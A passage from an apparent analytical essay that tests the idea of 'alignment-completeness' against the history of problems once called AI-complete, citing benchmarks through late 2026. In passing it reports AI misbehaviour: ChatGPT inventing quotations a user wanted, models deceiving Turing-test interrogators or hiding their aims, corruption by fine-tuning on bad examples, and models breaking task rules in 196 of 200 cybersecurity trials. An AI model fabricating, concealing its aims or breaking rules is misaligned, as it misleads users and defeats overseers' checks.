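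The experiments give this view some support. If training on 500 safe answers about harassment improves a model's behaviour on other subjects, the model presumably already had a general representation of good behaviour that the training drew on. Developers might then get much of what they want by selecting the right character, without teaching each virtue separately.

Sceptics can point out that training on a few thousand bad examples selects the wrong character just as easily. They also doubt that success with current models will last. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks problems are especially likely earlier, when systems become more powerful than humans, because they will then have many more possible actions,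 including ways to hide what they do.

People also disagree about how to describe what current models do. In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document that it couldn't read properly, and it made some up. Some people called this a hallucination, an ordinary error that better models would make less often. The user thought it was closer to lying, because the made-up quotations were just what he had hoped to find and came with no warning that the scan was hard to read. If the cause is a lack of ability, more capable models should do this less, but if training has rewarded answers that merely look good, they may make up more convincing quotations.

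If the optimists are right, newer models should also be harder to corrupt. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, the two most recent models were the least affected, and one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed. But that may be because its unusual design caused the fine-tuning method to leave much of its network untouched.

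## What happened to the problems once called AI-complete

Nobody has fully solved any part of alignment, so we can't yet test whether fully solving one part would solve the others. But researchers made a similar claim about AI-complete problems decades ago, and machines can now do many of the tasks they listed. We can therefore treat each "AI-complete" label as a prediction and check it.

If a problem is AI-complete, anyone who solves it should be able to solve the rest of AI with little extra work. A problem is therefore less likely to deserve the label if a specialised system solves it and is useless for everything else, and more likely to if the system that solves it also solves most of the others. The table lists ten well-known candidates and the kind of system that first did each job well enough for ordinary use.

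| Problem | Who called it AI-complete | What solved it, by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language understanding | Jargon File, 1991; Shapiro, 1992 | General models |
| Vision | Jargon File, 1991; Shapiro, 1992 | Specialised systems for labelling images, general models for answering questions about them |
| Machine translation | Yampolskiy, 2012 | Specialised systems |
| Speech understanding | Yampolskiy, 2012 | Specialised systems for dictation, general models for conversation |
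| Question answering | Yampolskiy, 2012 | Specialised systems for quiz questions, general models for conversation |
| The Turing test | Yampolskiy, 2012 | General models, in short tests |
| Programming | Yampolskiy, 2012 (as AI-hard) | General models, except for long projects |
| Bongard problems | Šekrst, 2020 | Unsolved when last tested |
| Driving | Later lists, citing Elon Musk, 2022 | Specialised systems, in chosen areas |
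| Coping with the unexpected | Yampolskiy, 2012 (as "software brittleness"); Šekrst, 2020 | Unsolved |

### Problems that specialised systems solved

Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016, when hundreds of millions of people already used it. The networks learned from sentences paired with their translations. They made mistakes, especially with rare languages and with sentences whose meaning depended on context, but Google offered a useful translator without building a general intelligence.

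Progress in vision and speech also began with narrow systems. By 2015, networks trained only to label photographs made fewer errors than a human tester on ImageNet, a standard collection of images, and phones could take dictation. Neither kind of system could explain a joke in a photograph or discuss what someone had just dictated, so they solved much less than the Jargon File's "The Vision Problem" and "The Natural Language Problem".

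Driving is the most surprising case, because a driver has to deal with other people as well as roads. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that autonomous vehicles have reached mass-scale deployment, with promising early safety records. It describes them as an exception, since other robots still struggle in unstructured environments. The companies choose where their cars operate, so the cars can't yet drive everywhere a person can.

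These systems are evidence that the tasks they perform are not AI-hard. If the translation service had solved an AI-hard problem, engineers could have adapted it with little effort to transcribe speech and drive cars. Instead, they spent years building separate systems with separate training data.

Translation looks like a better candidate for AI-completeness if a reduction may reuse the methods behind a solution, as Timothy Chow's definition allowed. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced a type of network called the transformer and tested it mainly on translation. Transformers now underlie nearly all large language models, so work on translation helped produce much more general systems. But those systems also took years of further research and vastly more computing power, and a reduction can involve only a little extra work.

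### Problems that waited for general models

Shapiro argued that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, and the systems that eventually did well had learned from enormous amounts of text. According to *Beyond rating scales*, an article on using language models in psychological assessment, 20 models had beaten the scores of people without expert training on standard tests of language understanding by September 2022. The tests included common-sense reasoning and word-sense disambiguation, which Yampolskiy had listed as a separate candidate for AI-completeness. Shapiro also expected a complete language system to be a complete intelligent system. The 2022 models were not complete intelligent systems, so either he was wrong or the tests covered only part of what he meant by understanding language.

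Question answering has improved since Watson. When Yampolskiy called it AI-complete, he specified that questions could refer back to earlier ones, which ordinary chatbots now handle. The remaining weakness is reliability. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes a test in which models answer questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

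The Turing test was the first problem Yampolskiy claimed to prove AI-complete. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) describe experiments they first reported in 2025. Each interrogator messaged a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine. In the "persona" versions, the researchers told the model to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

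| Machine | Judged human, 5-minute test | Judged human, 15-minute test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50 per cent, so three models passed when they had a persona. ELIZA's low scores show that interrogators weren't just guessing. The interrogators' questions matter more for AI-completeness than the scores do, because Yampolskiy's proof turns every problem that people can solve into a question for the examiner. But interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, and made small talk in 61 per cent. Ignorance was among the best signs that a witness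 was human, so a model sometimes had to withhold answers it could have given. The models passed a test of seeming human, which requires much less than solving every problem a human can solve.

Other experiments suggest that the result doesn't depend on one group of Americans. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises a study in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and recognised bots only 60 per cent of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers expected the Finnish language and culture to give a model away. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

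Models are less convincing when they speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging recorded dialogues could tell whether a machine was involved about 73 per cent of the time.

In 2012, Yampolskiy wrote that no program could do programming "outside of strictly restricted domains". Any leading chatbot can now write his example, a tic-tac-toe program, from a one-line request. Models can also write code for situations that nobody prepared them for in detail. The Claude agents in the study by Chen and colleagues programmed their own experiments on other models. In a November 2026 benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot by writing and running code. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

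Long projects are still difficult for AI models. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested models on professional tasks in 11 fields, including software engineering, chip design and law, with up to eight hours for each task. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, the best model completed 12 per cent of the tasks in November 2026, and every model scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered some models' scores. The 12 per cent covers all 11 fields, so it doesn't show how well models did at software engineering alone.

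Mueller's claim that solving one AI problem would solve the others fits this group best, because a single model can now translate, answer questions, hold a conversation and write programs. This is evidence that these problems belong together. But developers trained the models on text and code containing examples of all these skills, so the skills may have appeared together because of the training data. In that case, their appearing together doesn't show that programming, for example, reduces to conversation.

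### Problems still unsolved

Current models handle unforeseen situations far better than the expert systems of the 1980s did, but they still struggle with them in long computer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested AI agents on 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim expenses through an old reimbursement website. It must find the right amount among untidy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

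Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6 per cent of the tasks. On an earlier version of the benchmark, whose tasks took people about two minutes, the same model had scored 83.5 per cent. On the long tasks, agents forgot instructions, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and failed to check their work. These were bigger problems for Opus 4.8 than coding or clicking the right buttons. The agents spent less than 7 per cent of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

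Agents have improved since June. A November copy of Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* leaderboard lists 32 per cent as the highest tracked rate of full completion. Anthropic reported 41.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, but on modified tasks with modified grading. Companies reported most of the newer scores themselves.

Scores on unfamiliar games have risen much faster, and this problem could soon no longer count as unsolved. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The models sometimes mistook a new game for one they already knew, or finished a level without learning how the game worked. By 24 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, the ARC Prize Foundation's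 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

Physical tasks have been harder. Shapiro's list included robotics. In the humanoid benchmark that Laurente-Ticong describes, all nine models could steer the robot around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in the rack. They had trouble grasping objects, which people do without thinking.

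Bongard problems are visual puzzles that the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised. Each shows two groups of six pictures, and the solver must find the rule that separates them. An easy one might have triangles on the left and four-sided shapes on the right. *Bongard in Wonderland* (2024) tested vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. In one set of results, all eight scores were 100 per cent on problem 95 but only 50 to 67 per cent on problem 41. Guessing would give 50 per cent. When the models had to find the rule themselves, they succeeded only occasionally. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) proposes combining language models with small programs that can measure shapes precisely.

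These tests don't cover the newest models, so the verdict on Bongard problems is the least certain in the table. ARC Prize reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles where the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The model may also do well on Bongard problems.

Yampolskiy also listed judging a Turing test as a candidate AI-complete problem. Nine AI models that judged the spoken dialogues in *Human or Machine?* were right 45 per cent of the time on average. The best model was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for people.

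The unsolved problems are also evidence that one of the apparent successes, the five-minute Turing test, isn't AI-complete. If it were, a system that passed it should have led quickly to systems that could do everything else people can do. But GPT-5.5, which is newer than the three models that passed, completed only about 13 per cent of the long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim.

### The defence that only restricted versions were solved

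A supporter of AI-completeness can reply that machines have solved only restricted versions of these problems. A translation service doesn't have to handle sentences written to hide a question in them, and the self-driving cars stay in areas their operators chose. A commenter on *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a forum post about Jones and Bergen's results, argued that nobody should say AI has passed the test until it passes under harder conditions.

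Some supporters stated the restrictions in advance, so this defence isn't just an excuse. Shapiro limited his claim about vision to a broad sense of "interpreting". Yampolskiy's requirement that questions refer back to earlier ones came years before any chatbot could meet it. Chatbots now meet it, so either they have solved an AI-complete problem, in which case little work should remain on the others, or the requirement wasn't strict enough and supporters need to add another.

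People who call a problem AI-complete could keep adding requirements to it until only a system that can do everything a person can do would pass. The claim would then be true by definition, and no machine could be evidence against it. It would also be useless for planning. In 1991, an engineer who heard that vision was "just too hard" might reasonably have given up on building a machine that labels photographs. But if "vision" means answering any question about any picture as well as the best human could, calling it AI-complete doesn't show whether labeling photographs is too hard.

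The claim stays testable if supporters describe the full problem, including the possible inputs, the length of the test and the pass mark, before anyone solves it. Jones and Bergen suggest harder Turing tests that could last for hours, use experts in AI or psychology as interrogators, pay interrogators for correct answers, or let them practise with feedback.

The length of the test alone could make a large difference. Suppose one in 100 of a machine's replies reveals that it is a machine. It would pass a test with 10 replies about 90 per cent of the time, but one with 500 replies less than 1 per cent of the time. In the actual experiments, interrogators still couldn't pick out the person when the limit was increased from 5 to 15 minutes, so these models' replies may reveal them less often than one time in 100, or only when someone asks the right question.

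A supporter could then predict that any system able to pass a day-long test against paid experts would need only a little more work to handle the other problems in the table. If a system passed but still needed ten more years of development to do office work or load a dishwasher, the prediction would be wrong. Few people who have used the term "AI-complete" have made a prediction this definite.

Experts still disagree about whether general intelligence has arrived, so they can also disagree about whether the problems that general models solved were AI-complete. If today's models have the human-level intelligence that the Jargon File's claim requires, then language understanding and programming were solved when the claim implied they would be. If they don't, the claim was wrong even about these problems, because machines learned to do them without that intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation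 published GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 per cent but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Jones and Bergen think that no single test of intelligence could be decisive.

### What this implies for alignment

Critics of alignment-completeness can use this history to question the argument that anyone who could build a safe oracle could build a fully aligned AI. That argument resembles Shapiro's argument about language. Both start from everything the task could involve and leave out easier versions that would still be useful. A translation program is useful even if it fails on contrived sentences, and an oracle that answers only chemistry questions might be useful too.

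Some people have applied the old judgements to alignment. One critic of OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research doubted that such research would be easier for AI than dangerous tasks. The critic relied on "AGI-completeness", the idea that a large class of tasks all have about the same difficulty, and suggested that driving and recognising objects in images belong to that class. Specialised systems now do both, while the robots of late 2026 still can't load a washing machine, so these tasks haven't turned out to be equally difficult.

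Supporters of alignment-completeness can also cite this history. The specialised systems work under familiar conditions, and the remaining difficulty is mainly handling situations that nobody anticipated. Full value alignment requires a system to handle those situations without later correction. Supporters can accept that honesty under ordinary conditions is as achievable as ordinary translation, and still argue that honesty in every situation requires a general solution. Several of the old problems went unsolved for decades until one kind of system solved them. Alignment may follow the same pattern, with years of narrow fixes before one method handles most of it.

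An important weakness of the comparison between capability and alignment is that capability failures are easy to see and retry. When a robot drops the laundry, everyone can see it and the engineers can try again. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which a model controlling real robot arms stood three bottles upright in only 5 of 10 attempts. After researchers improved the control software, the same model succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Researchers solved most of the problems in the table through this kind of repeated trial and correction.

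Alignment failures can be harder to detect than translation errors. Jones, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models", and adds that they seem to be really good at it. In his experiment, the researchers knew which witness was the machine, so they could count how often it fooled people. A company whose model hides its aims has no known answer to check against, and may not get a second chance to align the model if it is powerful enough. Specialised fixes could therefore fail in alignment even though specialised systems worked for translation.

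Some alignment failures are easy to see, though. According to Tamindir, models broke at least one task rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials in SemiAnalysis's alignment tests. Developers can work on failures like these in the ordinary way. How far the record of problems once called AI-complete applies to alignment depends on how many of the dangerous failures are also visible.

The sample is also small. It has only ten problems, and they aren't independent, because a single advance in language models settled several of them. They are also the famous ones, and hardly anyone has gone back to score Yampolskiy's more obscure candidates, such as dreaming. People may remember translation and driving partly because machines' success at them was so striking.

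How much we should trust the label "AI-complete" depends on how often researchers apply it wrongly. Suppose they apply it to 90 per cent of the problems that really are complete, and also to 60 per cent of those that aren't. Someone who thought a problem equally likely to be complete or not should then raise their estimate only to 60 per cent when researchers call it complete. If researchers wrongly labelled only 10 per cent of the problems that aren't complete, the estimate should rise to 90 per cent. To find the true rate of wrong labels, we would need a list of the problems that researchers considered and decided were not AI-complete, and nobody seems to have kept one. Chess is one of the few clear examples, and Yampolskiy excluded it only after programs had beaten the world champion.

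The record is therefore a reason to put less weight on a researcher's feeling that a problem "needs everything", though it doesn't show exactly how much less. Past misjudgments, such as those about vision in 1991, would not weaken an argument that specifies a reduction, for example by showing step by step how a team with a reliably honest AI would get full value alignment in, say, another 10,000 hours of work.
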